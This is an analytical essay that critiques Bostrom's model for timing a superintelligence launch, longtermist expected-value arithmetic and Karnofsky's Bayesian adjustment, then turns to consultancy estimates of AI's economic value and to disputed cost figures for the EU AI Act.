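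Some of the waiting times are far too exact. The last version of the model gives a wait of 3.1 days for a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 0.1 percent a year, and 825.0 years for a starting risk of 99 percent with a 3 percent discount rate. In the table without discounting, one cell wrongly repeats its neighbour's 14.3 years, while the formula gives 31.4. Bostrom seems to have foreseen the problem, because he opens the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by advising readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

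The 825-year delay also reveals a flaw in the model's structure. The model gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, regardless of age, so a few people live for centuries without help from AI. In the model, about nine of the people alive today would still be alive at launch.

The same simplification makes short waits look more harmful than they are. Bostrom writes that 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, about 0.75 percent of the world's population. His model has 2.5 percent dying each year. If the death rate at launch were 0.75 percent and the risk were falling by 10 percent a year, the decision-maker would wait until the risk reached 6 percent instead of 19 percent. The right figure is somewhere in between, because the people now alive will die at a faster rate as they get older. The error favours an early launch, and better data on AI would not remove it.

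The most elaborate models separate the time before anyone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI) from any pause between building it and deploying it. AGI is roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress once researchers can study the real system. In his scenarios, the risk first falls by 70 percent a year and eventually by only 2 percent. The best plan is then usually to develop AGI quickly and pause for a few months or years before deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advantage of pausing after AGI is built, rather than before, depends on the assumption that safety work achieves most at that stage.

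Medical advances could also lengthen lives without superintelligence, so fewer people would die while waiting for it. Bostrom calculates what would happen if death rates fell sharply just as AGI became available, but he gives no probability for this. One critic on LessWrong, where he also posted the paper, called that a glaring omission in an argument based on the daily death toll.

### Footnote 21

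Another LessWrong reader found a more basic problem in a footnote, where Bostrom says that the probability of doom could more generally stand for the expected fraction of people who die at the launch. The reader pointed out that a launch would then be worthwhile under the simple model even if it were certain to kill 97 percent of humanity, provided the survivors got 1,400 years each. The average person would get 42 years, more than the 40 they have now. A launch with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone would get the same score.

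The reader added that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble worse than the mass killing, because the killing would leave survivors who could have descendants. Someone horrified by the mass killing therefore has even more reason to refuse the gamble.

Bostrom replied that the simple model was not meant to show that a 97 percent risk is "acceptable", and that saying so would be highly misleading. The model shows only that, under its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at any risk up to that level. Because it ignores distribution and diminishing returns, he went on to build other models, though even the most elaborate of these leave out much that is relevant. He also said there may be reasons to treat a lottery that kills a random part of the population differently from letting technology progress, even if the outcomes were exactly parallel.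 Some people also object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance beforehand.

The first part of this reply is a correct reading of the formula, but Bostrom had invited the other reading by titling the table with the 97.1 percent figure "Acceptable AI-risk if post-AGI life expectancy is 1,400 years". His point about the lottery is also reasonable, but it depends on a moral distinction that isn't in his equations.

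The reader accepted the correction about the word "acceptable" but replied that the objection also applies to the later models, since the launch in each of them happens while some risk remains. In the version without discounting, a starting risk of 50 percent and progress of 5 percent a year lead to a launch at a risk of 32 percent. The reader's reply seems right, and it is an objection to the model itself. Jones had acknowledged the same problem in his own model.

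Even a little concern for future generations delays the launch considerably. The same reader supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, this supposition moves the launch from year nine to about year 20 and cuts the risk at launch from 19 to 6 percent. Bostrom's waiting times would therefore be of little use to a government that gave future people even modest weight.

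If the recommended wait under the model is three years today, it will be two years next year, because a year of safety work will have lowered the risk by then. One of the reader's objections, that the model would lead to a new three-year wait every year for ever, is therefore wrong.

### The argument over presentation

Other critics on LessWrong accepted the calculations but objected to how Bostrom presented them. The most persistent critic argued that his ethical framework practically determines the answer, because anyone who cares only about the lifespans of living people, and assumes that only AI can greatly extend them, will accept large risks to develop it. The critic thought this was the most important thing for readers to know, and complained that Bostrom often stated his conclusions without the assumptions they depend on.

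Bostrom asked whether he could have put the assumption "more up front than in the title", since the subtitle is *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*. The critic replied that existing people care about their children and humanity's survival. A paper for existing people could therefore have given weight to those concerns, and readers can't tell from the subtitle that this one mostly counts years of life.

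Bostrom defended the project on other grounds as well:

- He would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or the one he would endorse after weighing everything. It might still be one element of a better view, or one group of votes in a "moral parliament" of ethical theories, so it is worth knowing what it implies.
- Governments usually act on a narrower basis still, since they give little weight to foreigners who are alive today.
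- His earlier papers had explored what follows from counting all future people, and philosophers often work through a position without adopting it.
- The paper does discuss people's concern for their families. Concern for one's children favours a later launch, and concern for one's parents favours an earlier one.

The critic agreed that governments care less about future people than about present ones, but said this is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

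The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was harsher in *Full speed ahead!*, where he calls the statement of scope "a kind of deniability clause". If anyone objects to the policy's recklessness, he argues, Bostrom can say that he was only working out where one perspective leads. Häggström says Bostrom should take responsibility for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving the one about future generations for later.

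Häggström's complaint about motive is hard to assess, and it could apply to anyone who publishes a conditional result. An honest modeller ought to state the scope of an analysis. Bostrom does so in the subtitle, the abstract and a section on his framework, and he writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". It is fairer to judge him on whether he keeps to that scope when he states his conclusions.

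Bostrom does not always make clear that he is taking a person-affecting view. The abstract opens by comparing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and mentions that view only in the next sentence. In his conclusions, he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without the qualification. But unlike a failed operation, a failed launch of superintelligence would leave nobody else alive. The analogy is appropriate only if that difference doesn't matter, a question Bostrom has set aside.

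Bostrom also words the claim differently in different versions. In the paper on his website, he writes that it becomes "clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, but in the forum version he writes "plausible". The weaker word is better because the claim depends on how dangerous AI is and whether it would cure ageing, and the model takes both as given. Readers could also easily take a statement about life expectancy as advice. The critics are right about these sentences, but their complaint is about the rhetoric and doesn't undermine the calculation.

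Häggström's strongest point is about consent. A surgeon asks the patient first, but Bostrom never discusses whether humanity should agree to the operation. Häggström thinks unanimous consent is too much to ask, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this. Still, a better estimate of life expectancy wouldn't answer his objection, because it is about who has the right to decide.

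Häggström also objects that Bostrom's calculations in some cases favour an immediate launch at a risk of 95 percent. Without discounting, they do so only when safety never improves. He is more worried that policymakers will take the paper literally, a prospect he says gives him nightmares.

### What the press kept

Most people who heard about the paper probably saw a summary of it. The widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the abstract in February 2026, in a post titled *Optimal timing for superintelligence*. Its readers saw the surgery comparison first and then the term "person-affecting", which few people outside philosophy would recognise as a decision to ignore future generations.

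Press accounts differed in how much of the danger they conveyed. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* led with the 1,400-year lifespans and stressed that no clinical evidence supports them. It mentioned catastrophic risks, but its opening did not indicate how large they were. A reader could easily conclude that Bostrom would accept a small chance of annihilation for a great benefit. His abstract makes a much stronger claim, that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting".

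Three articles in the Brazilian business magazine Exame on May 11 showed the danger clearly. Exame's *'Todos morrem mesmo'* (2026) ("'Everyone dies anyway'") said that launching would still be "mathematically justifiable" if AI destroyed humanity in 96 cases out of 100. The arithmetic is right, since a 4 percent chance of 1,400 years has an expected value of 56 years, but Bostrom had rejected the "justifiable" interpretation on LessWrong. The article did explain that he was considering only people alive today and did not recommend an immediate launch.

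Exame's *Arriscar a extinção para viver 1.400 anos?* (2026) ("Risk extinction to live 1,400 years?") printed the inequality and explained both inputs, but its headline said that, for this philosopher, the risk of AI is worth it. That presented a conditional result as Bostrom's personal opinion, as some reports did with Jones a month later.

The remaining article presented Bostrom's claim about people's interests as a claim about what they want. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should, other things equal, prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. In the headline of *Quem quer IA mais rápida?* (2026), Exame asked who wants faster AI and answered "the old, the sick and the poor, says study". Bostrom didn't survey any of these groups, and he warns in a footnote that people's stated preferences may not match these interests. He gives the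 example of an old person who would rather wait for the sake of a beloved grandchild.

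## Very large expected-value estimates and the case against taking them literally

In his 2026 timing model, Bostrom counted only people alive now, a choice that Häggström criticised. Thirteen years earlier he had counted everyone who might ever live. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), supposed that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and that at least a billion people could live on it sustainably. If each of them lives for about 100 years, the future could hold 10¹⁶ lives, or ten million billion. He then considered lowering the probability of an existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸:

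10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸.

In expectation, this tiny reduction is worth at least 100 million lives.

Bostrom's larger estimate of 10⁵² future lives of ordinary length includes minds that run on computers across the reachable universe. He calculates that even if this estimate has only a 1 percent chance of being correct, lowering existential risk by 10⁻²⁰ (a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point) would be worth 10²⁰ lives. But 10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰, so his printed figure is too low by a factor of ten billion. Correcting an error of this size would not change his conclusion, so the figure isn't working as a measurement.

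Bostrom assumes that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs. He recommends maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, but calls this a rule of thumb at best. He also warns that estimates of the risk rely heavily on subjective judgement. His multiplication gives the value that a reduction in the risk would have if somebody could achieve one.

### Lives per dollar

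A donor choosing between causes also needs to know how much risk a dollar removes. An early draft by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, contains an example about AI, which the critical essay *Against longtermism* reproduces. Suppose that $1 billion of well-targeted grants could reduce the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 0.001 percent, and that the future holds one quadrillion (10¹⁵) lives. Then

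10¹⁵ × 10⁻⁵ / 10⁹ = 10 lives per dollar.

The draft's benchmark is a malaria charity that saves a life for about $3,500. The AI grants would save 35,000 lives for the same money. But the 0.001 percent figure is an assumption, and a critic could assume one a thousand times smaller with no less evidence.

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) argues that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today. Its estimate of the expected number of future people is so large because a 50 percent chance that nobody lives after us only halves the number, while a 0.01 percent chance that humanity fills the Milky Way adds at least 10³² to it. The largest scenario that a reader considers possible therefore determines nearly the whole estimate.

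In Greaves and MacAskill's pandemic example, $250 billion of spending would lower the risk of extinction this century by about 1 in 2.2 million, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper. The *Summary* puts the benefit at around 200 million lives saved for each $100, given 10²⁴ future people. Malaria nets save 0.025 lives for each $100. Greaves and MacAskill's table gives 10¹⁴ future people if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. With that figure, the pandemic spending would save about 0.018 lives for each $100, slightly fewer than the nets.

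### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had argued against such calculations in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He had met many people who believed that preventing sudden extinction must be the best cause because any imaginable probability of success would justify it. He thought this reasoning left them open to "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to use magic to harm an unimaginable number of people if refused. However unlikely the threat, some number of victims is large enough for the expected value to favour paying. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2020) gave the mugger a new argument drawn from research on existential risk.

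Karnofsky gives the example of choosing between a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one. The website BeerAdvocate handled the same problem by treating each beer as if it already had ten reviews at the site's average score, 3.66. Under that rule, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70. The ten imaginary reviews act as a prior, which is what someone believes before seeing the evidence.

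For charities, Karnofsky proposed a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) for both the prior and the error in the estimate. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. If the prior has mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and an estimate x has an error with standard deviation σ, the new best guess is

(μ₀/σ₀² + x/σ²) / (1/σ₀² + 1/σ²).

The posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by its precision (one divided by its variance). If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that one unit is a typical difference between actions, the formula reduces to x / (1 + σ²), where x is the estimate and σ is the standard deviation of its error.

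If the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an estimate of 100 with a standard error of 10 moves the expected value to 100/101, or about 1. An estimate of 1,000 with a standard error of 100 moves it to only 1,000/10,001, or about 0.1. The second estimate has less effect because its error is also ten times as large, which reduces its weight to about a hundredth of the first estimate's.

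Karnofsky's own example uses an even rougher estimate, whose error is as large as the claimed value, X. The best guess is then X/(X² + 1), or just under 1/X. He contrasts this with the usual way of being cautious, which is to assume a 99.99 percent chance that the estimate is worthless and multiply the claim by the remaining 0.01 percent. For a claim of one million, that discount leaves 100, while Karnofsky's formula leaves about one millionth. Someone can always overcome the fixed discount, severe as it looks, by making a big enough claim.

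Independent evidence can make a large claim credible. A single estimate of 10 with an error of 10 moves belief only to 0.1, but a hundred such estimates with unrelated errors have a combined error of 1 and move it to 5. Karnofsky therefore gives more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support. A multiplication like Bostrom's is still only one line of analysis when many people repeat it.

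### Whether larger claims must persuade less

The result depends heavily on the normal prior, which gives a value above 10 a probability of about one in 10²³ and a value above 100 a probability below one in 10²⁰⁰⁰. Anyone who adopts this prior has practically ruled out such large values before seeing any evidence. Critics of Karnofsky pointed out that vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charitable spending in rich ones, a gap that would be almost impossible under a normal prior.

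A fat-tailed prior allows for rare but enormous values. One example is the Cauchy distribution, which has a peak like the normal distribution's but puts the probability of a value above 100 at about 1 in 300. The table compares the two, and the Cauchy figures are new calculations. Both priors are centred on zero, and the errors are normally distributed in both cases.

| Estimate | Error | Best guess, normal prior | Best guess, Cauchy prior |
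|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 98 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 980 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 | about 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | about 1 |

When the estimate is accurate to within 10 percent, someone with the Cauchy prior can take it almost literally and will find a larger claim more persuasive. When the error is as large as the claim, the size of the claim makes almost no difference. The Cauchy distribution is the boundary case because its probability of a value above X falls in proportion as X rises. With fatter tails, the mugger's argument works again, because the probability falls more slowly than X rises. Karnofsky later called the comparison between these two rates the crucial question.

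Comments under the 2011 post show how hard it is to choose a prior. Toby Ord agreed that people should adjust their estimates, just as they should expect someone who scores 150 on an IQ test to score lower on the next one. But he argued that neither a normal nor a log-normal distribution is right for cases like the mugger. Another commenter, David Barry, started from an estimate that a treatment saves a life for $100 and assumed that it came from the top 5 percent of charities. The typical charity then spends about $4,500 to save a life if the middle 95 percent of charities differ in effectiveness by up to a factor of 10,000, but only about $260 if they differ by up to a factor of 10.

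The other premise is that error grows with the size of the claim. If the error stayed at 10, someone with the normal prior would move to about 10 after seeing an estimate of 1,000, but only to about 1 after seeing an estimate of 100. Larger claims move that person less only when the error grows faster than the square root of the claim.

There is good reason to expect this in calculations like Bostrom's, where the errors in several rough quantities compound. But such errors are multiplicative, and the log-normal distribution describes them better. Suppose the prior and the error are both log-normal and centred on 1, each with a typical spread of a factor of ten. A claim of 1,000 then moves the median of one's beliefs to about 32, and a claim of one million moves it to 1,000. The discount grows with the claim, but larger claims still raise the median more. They would raise it less only if the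 multiplicative error also grew quickly enough, as it might if each additional zero came from an additional guess.

The striking version of Karnofsky's result depends on particular assumptions, which he never claimed to have established. He wrote that he trusted his intuitions more than the formal framework. His more general point, that a rough estimate should move a reader less than a careful one, doesn't require a normal prior. But nobody can tell from the estimate alone how much less it should move them.

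### The optimizer's curse

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described a related problem, which they called the optimizer's curse. Suppose that 100 charities each do 10 units of good for a given sum, and that a donor has an unbiased estimate for each, with a standard error of 4. Some estimates will be too high, and the highest will be around 20 on average. A donor who picks the charity with the highest estimate will therefore expect about twice as much good as it will do, even though none of the estimates was biased.

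Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) applies the optimizer's curse to philanthropy and notes that Karnofsky's post doesn't mention it directly. A Bayesian adjustment addresses both problems, but the curse is the safer argument because it doesn't depend on a normal prior. It arises whenever someone picks the best of several noisy estimates.

The curse doesn't always mean that the donor chose badly. If every estimate has the same error and the same prior, the adjustment reduces them all without changing their order. The order changes when some estimates are much noisier than others, because the noisiest are the most likely to rank first by luck. Estimates of existential risk reduction are among the noisiest that donors compare, so a donor who searches many causes for the highest expected value should be particularly suspicious if one of these estimates ranks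 first.

### Thorstad's three mistakes

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count fully and that people should maximise expected value. He then looks for errors in how longtermists, who give priority to the far future, set up their calculations.

The first concerns time. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives require humanity to survive for a billion years, or ten million centuries. For the chance of that to reach even 10⁻⁸, the risk of extinction has to stay below about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put the risk in this century at 15 to 20 percent, which is about 100,000 times higher. A reduction that looks minuscule over a billion years therefore requires a very large reduction in every century, and people alive now have little control over most of those centuries.

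Thorstad next considers background risk, the danger from everything that a project doesn't address. A study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimates the value of spending $250 billion to cut biological risk by 1 percent, assuming that ten billion people will otherwise live for another million years. In one of its models, each year of life saved costs $18 to $50. If humanity faces a total risk of 20 percent a century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, because something else would probably end humanity soon anyway. If the spending lowers biological risk only in the present century, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000.

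Thorstad's remaining correction concerns population. MacAskill imagines ten billion people living in each century for 500 million years, a total of 50 quadrillion lives. Demographers expect birth rates to stay low, and Thorstad cites a projection by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion people have yet to be born.

| Change to the calculation | Thorstad's example | Size of the effect |
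|---|---|---|
| Risk per century instead of over all time | Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ reduction | Requires a risk about 100,000 times below today's |
| Background risk | Biosecurity spending | Cost per life-year rises 400-fold at 20% risk a century, hardly at all at 1% |
| Effect limited to this century | The same spending, after the change above | Cost rises a further 5-fold at 20% risk, 100-fold at 1% |
| Expected births instead of the number the Earth could hold | MacAskill's future population | About 2 million times fewer lives |
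| Slower settlement of other planets | A model by Christian Tarsney | Requires a risk of extinction about 10 times lower |

The corrections for time and background risk greatly reduce Bostrom's estimate. If the risk is 20 percent in every century, humanity can expect about five centuries of life if it survives this one, counting the present century. With a billion lives in each century, lowering this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ saves 50 lives in expectation instead of 100 million. If the risk in later centuries is 1 percent, the same reduction saves about 1,000.

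Multiplying all these corrections together would overstate their combined effect. At a 20 percent risk per century, ten billion people a century gives only about 40 billion expected future lives, already close to the demographers' total. Lowering the population as well would make a fairly small difference, far less than another factor of 2 million.

The corrections also depend on guesses about the distant future. If humanity survives this century and the danger then falls almost to zero for good, the estimate rises from 50 lives back to 100 million. Thorstad calls this the Time of Perils Hypothesis and doubts it, but he mostly sets it aside in this paper. Low birth rates could also reverse over thousands of years, or matter less if digital minds make up most of the population. Thorstad grants that future populations are uncertain, and suggests that if earlier authors missed three important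 factors, there are probably others nobody has considered.

Thorstad (2023) argues in *High risk, low reward* that, across a range of assumptions, a higher existential risk makes reducing it less valuable, because the future saved is likely to be short. Someone who thinks humanity faces a 20 percent risk every century can't also value its survival at 10¹⁶ lives unless they can explain why the danger will soon pass.

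### Replies from defenders

Defenders of large estimates answer that their conclusions hold even if the estimates are cut drastically. Dividing Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of 200 million lives saved per $100 of pandemic spending by a billion still leaves 0.2 lives, eight times as many as the same amount spent on malaria nets would save. They can also point out that estimates of the size of the future, unlike a stranger's unsupported claim, draw on astronomers' counts of stars and estimates of how long the Earth will remain habitable.

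This reply works better for the number of possible lives than for the effect of the spending. Astronomers have no evidence on whether $1 billion of grants would cut the risk from AI by 0.001 percent, cut it by a billionth of that, or raise it by making dangerous research easier. If the grants are about as likely to increase the risk as to reduce it, their expected value could be close to zero or negative, however many people the future might hold. Applying a fixed discount to a positive estimate would make it smaller but couldn't make it negative.

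Another reply is that a rough number is better than an unstated one. Ord said in his exchange with Karnofsky that he and his colleagues published unadjusted cost-effectiveness figures because they had no other calculated figures to publish, and that readers could treat them as raw data. He and other commenters added that the post argues only against calculating expected value badly, not against maximising it. Amodei thought this missed the practical point. He replied that expected value may be the right goal, but that writing down probabilities and payoffs is often a poor way to reach it, much as a physicist can in principle analyse anything in terms of elementary particles but usually shouldn't.

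Karnofsky acknowledged that outsiders can check a formula for fairness and consistency, whereas a gut feeling can be an excuse for believing what one wants. He still preferred to state his intuitions openly when the available formulas left out too much. GiveWell's experience gave him some support. In *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, GiveWell's follow-up to the 2011 post, he reported major problems in one of the most prominent sources of cost-effectiveness estimates for aid. But GiveWell could find those problems only because somebody had published the estimates. Publishing a rough number seems right as long as readers learn which parts are guesses, but ranking charities by it is much harder to defend.

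The strongest reply is that the case for reducing AI risk over the coming decades doesn't need astronomical numbers. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, write that the standard argument for longtermism starts from worryingly high levels of risk from technologies such as AI, so it doesn't depend on tiny probabilities like those in Pascal's mugging. An argument for safety spending can also leave out future generations, as Jones's does.

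The AI example in Greaves and MacAskill's draft counts a quadrillion future lives. If it counted only the roughly eight billion people alive today and kept the other inputs, $1 billion in grants would save 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. That is between three and four times the cost of saving a life from malaria, but far below the $10 million value that American regulators place on a life. If the grants cut the risk by 0.01 percent instead of 0.001 percent, the cost would fall to $1,250 per life, and AI safety would save lives more cheaply than the malaria charity.

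Without the astronomical figures, the comparison depends on how much the spending achieves, which was also the weak point in Jones's model. Researchers can at least look for evidence about that. Thorstad's objections also mostly disappear, since people alive today benefit from surviving this century even if the next one is dangerous. For them, a higher risk from AI strengthens the case for reducing it, provided the spending removes a fixed share of the risk.

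### Karnofsky's later work on AI

Karnofsky later led Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that made risks from advanced AI a major priority in 2016. In a 2021 series of essays, he argued that the 21st century could be the most important in human history, mainly because of AI, and in 2025 he joined Anthropic. Someone who knew only the formula in his 2011 post might see this as a reversal, because few causes have attracted such large claims with so little evidence.

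He had limited the argument well before then. Replying to critics around 2013, he agreed that a Bayesian adjustment doesn't undermine the case for charities that work on existential risk, but he thought it does undermine the case for a charity that relies on the size of the stakes and has no strong argument for its own effectiveness. His prior was about how much better one action is than another. Because helping people today can also have large indirect effects on the future, he doubted that work to prevent extinction could be astronomically better than everything else.

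GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* defends "cluster thinking", which means weighing several lines of argument and limiting the influence of any uncertain one. It implies that people should hesitate more before acting on a shaky argument than on a solid one, even if both imply the same probability of success. Someone who reasons this way can support work on AI because several separate considerations favour it, without relying on a figure such as 10¹⁶.

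Karnofsky's later career is compatible with the 2011 argument but doesn't confirm it. He came to believe that AI could plausibly transform the world within decades and that useful work was available, and neither belief relies on a tiny probability of an enormous payoff. But because he made the adjustment largely by judgement, an outsider can't calculate how much evidence it should have taken to change his mind.

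## Industry and consultancy estimates of AI's value in arguments over regulation

The large numbers in arguments over regulation are usually sums of money rather than future lives. Consultancies, banks and lobby groups want lawmakers to read their published estimates of what AI could add to the economy or what a law could cost it. The best-known estimates of AI's benefits are PwC's $15.7 trillion by 2030, McKinsey's $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year, and Goldman Sachs's 7 percent of world GDP. Each firm counted something different, although the figures look like rival estimates of the same quantity.

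### PwC's $15.7 trillion

The accounting and consulting firm PwC announced its figure in June 2017. *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018), a PwC technical report, explains the method. PwC's economists first estimated how AI affects productivity and how many jobs companies would automate. Experts then scored product lines from 1 to 5 on criteria such as how much AI could improve quality or save customers time. Finally, the economists put both sets of results into a simulation of the world economy, in which households and firms respond to changes in prices and trade.

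PwC assumed that without AI, world GDP would grow from $75 trillion in 2016 to $114 trillion in 2030. It estimated that AI could make GDP in 2030 up to 14 percent higher, which is the source of the $15.7 trillion figure. That would raise average growth from about 3 to 4 percent a year.

About 58 percent of the gain in 2030 comes from consumers, who buy more because AI makes products better, more personal and eventually cheaper. PwC's economists acknowledge that they had little quantitative research for turning quality scores into inputs for the simulation. They tested this step by cutting the effect of quality by 35 percent, which lowered the total only to $15.2 trillion. Their most pessimistic test delays the level of adoption they expected by 2030 until 2040, and the gain in 2030 is then $11.2 trillion.

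They call this the minimum across their scenarios, but none of the scenarios covers AI turning out to be much less useful than they assumed. PwC has since published a wider range. According to Our Today, PwC's newer research estimates a boost of 15 percentage points by 2035, 8 points if there is less trust and cooperation, and 1 point in a pessimistic scenario. The highest figure has hardly changed since 2018, while the lowest has fallen from about 10 percent to 1.

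PwC's *Economic impact of AI by 2030* describes the original $15.7 trillion figure as the potential "size of the economic prize", not a direct estimate of future growth. A financial crisis or a trade war could cancel the gain. The baseline also assumes that technology keeps improving at its historical rate, so some of AI's contribution may only keep growth at its usual pace. Nobody will therefore be able to check the figure just by looking up world GDP in 2030.

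PwC wrote that GDP "could be up to" 14 percent higher as a result of AI. *The global economy will be $16 trillion bigger by 2030* (Chainey, 2017), written for the World Economic Forum, soon dropped the qualification and stated that GDP "will be" 14 percent higher.

### McKinsey's $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion

In June 2023 the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, estimated that generative AI could add the equivalent of $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year across the 63 business uses it examined. This was an estimate of the potential value of those uses, not of what companies were already earning from them.

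Gordon and Murray (2023) quoted the range accurately in Fortune, but their headline gave only the $4.4 trillion figure. The National (2023) gave both ends of the range but changed the quantity being measured to "global corporate profits".

The value of a use of AI can differ from both the profit it generates and its effect on GDP. Suppose AI saves insurance companies $1 billion a year in handling claims. If competition forces them to cut premiums by the same amount, their customers get the benefit and their profits don't change. The effect on GDP depends partly on whether the people who used to handle the claims find other productive work.

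### Goldman Sachs's 7 percent

Goldman Sachs had published its estimate that March in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*. Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues started from a US database of the tasks in more than 900 occupations. They judged that AI could affect 13 of 39 types of work activity, and assumed it could handle tasks up to level 4 on a seven-level scale of difficulty. Working out the interest cost of financing a new building is a level 4 task, while analysing the cost of medical care at all US hospitals is level 6. On these assumptions, they estimated that AI could automate a quarter of work tasks in the United States and 18 percent of work worldwide.

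To get from tasks to growth, Hatzius and colleagues assumed that about 7 percent of American workers would lose their jobs to AI and that most would find new jobs that were slightly less productive. They also assumed that workers who used AI in their existing jobs would become more productive at about the rate found in studies of early adopters. On these assumptions, US productivity growth would rise by about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, starting when roughly half of businesses had adopted the technology. Their estimate for the world was 1.4 points a year, which they translated into a 7 percent increase in annual GDP, or almost $7 trillion. The 7 percent is an increase in the level of GDP, not a yearly growth rate.

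An extra 1.4 points a year for ten years compounds to about 15 percent, twice the published figure. Slower adoption in poorer countries might account for part of the difference, but Hatzius and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

In its sensitivity analysis, Goldman Sachs was much franker about uncertainty than PwC. It estimated that AI could raise annual US productivity growth by anywhere from 0.3 to 3 percentage points, depending on how capable AI becomes and how fast companies adopt it. The bank considered the result too uncertain to include in its baseline forecasts yet, but people quoted the 7 percent figure as its forecast.

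Goldman Sachs' actual forecast was more modest. By October 2023, according to The National, the bank expected AI to add no more than 0.1 percentage points to US growth before 2027. Its *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* gives a boost of 0.4 percentage points by 2034. In *AI is showing very positive signs of boosting GDP*, which the bank published a year after the original estimate, Joseph Briggs said he did not expect a large effect on productivity until more companies used AI in their regular work.

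### What the three figures count

| Estimate | What it counts | Main condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, 2017 | World GDP in 2030 compared with a baseline | Adoption follows PwC's projections and nothing else changes | Up to $15.7 trillion |
| McKinsey, 2023 | Value of 63 business uses of generative AI | Companies put those uses into practice | $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | World GDP after ten years of faster productivity growth | About half of businesses have adopted AI before the ten years begin | 7 percent, or almost $7 trillion |

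All three are conditional results, and none has much in common with what statisticians could measure by 2025. In the US national accounts for that year, the parts of AI large enough to matter were mainly investment in data centres and sales of cloud and AI services. Building a data centre raises GDP even if nobody ever uses it productively, and imported chips add nothing to American GDP. High spending on AI in 2025 and 2026 therefore doesn't confirm estimates of what people would gain from using it. Nor does it refute them, because the conditions in the table had not yet come about. (The economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast, which is much lower, uses a similar task-by-task method.)

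The three estimates are also a poor guide to what a regulation would cost. Anyone who claims that a safety law puts $15.7 trillion at risk needs to know how much of that gain the law would prevent, and PwC didn't model any law. The closest it came was a test of slow adoption, in which more than two-thirds of the gain remains in 2030 even when the world takes ten years longer to adopt AI. In PwC's newer research, the full gain depends partly on trust and clear governance, so supporters of regulation could cite PwC's research as well.

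### The AI Act and the €31 billion

Opponents of regulation also use estimates of what a particular law would cost, as they did with the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021. The law's main duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that schools use to assess students. Providers of these systems must meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy.

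The Commission had paid CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone to study the proposal. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) estimated how much staff time each requirement would take. For a company that did not already meet any of the requirements, it put the cost of compliance at 17 percent of the company's investment in a high-risk system. It also calculated an upper bound for the whole economy by assuming that every AI system was high-risk and that no company already met any of the requirements.

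In July the Center for Data Innovation (CDI), a Washington think tank, published its own report on the cost of the Act, written by Benjamin Mueller. The accompanying press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, put the cost at €10.9 billion a year by 2025. Mueller also claimed that the Act would reduce investment in AI by almost 20 percent, and that a small business could face costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk product.

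CEPS replied in September, in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), that the CDI had probably multiplied the 17 percent by an upper estimate of all investment in AI between 2021 and 2025. If so, that estimate must have been about €182 billion, since 17 percent of that is €31 billion. But Renda and colleagues had assumed that only 10 percent of AI systems would be high-risk, and the Commission expected between 5 and 15 percent.

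The table applies the correction to the CDI's total. The figures in the last column are new arithmetic, not CEPS's published results.

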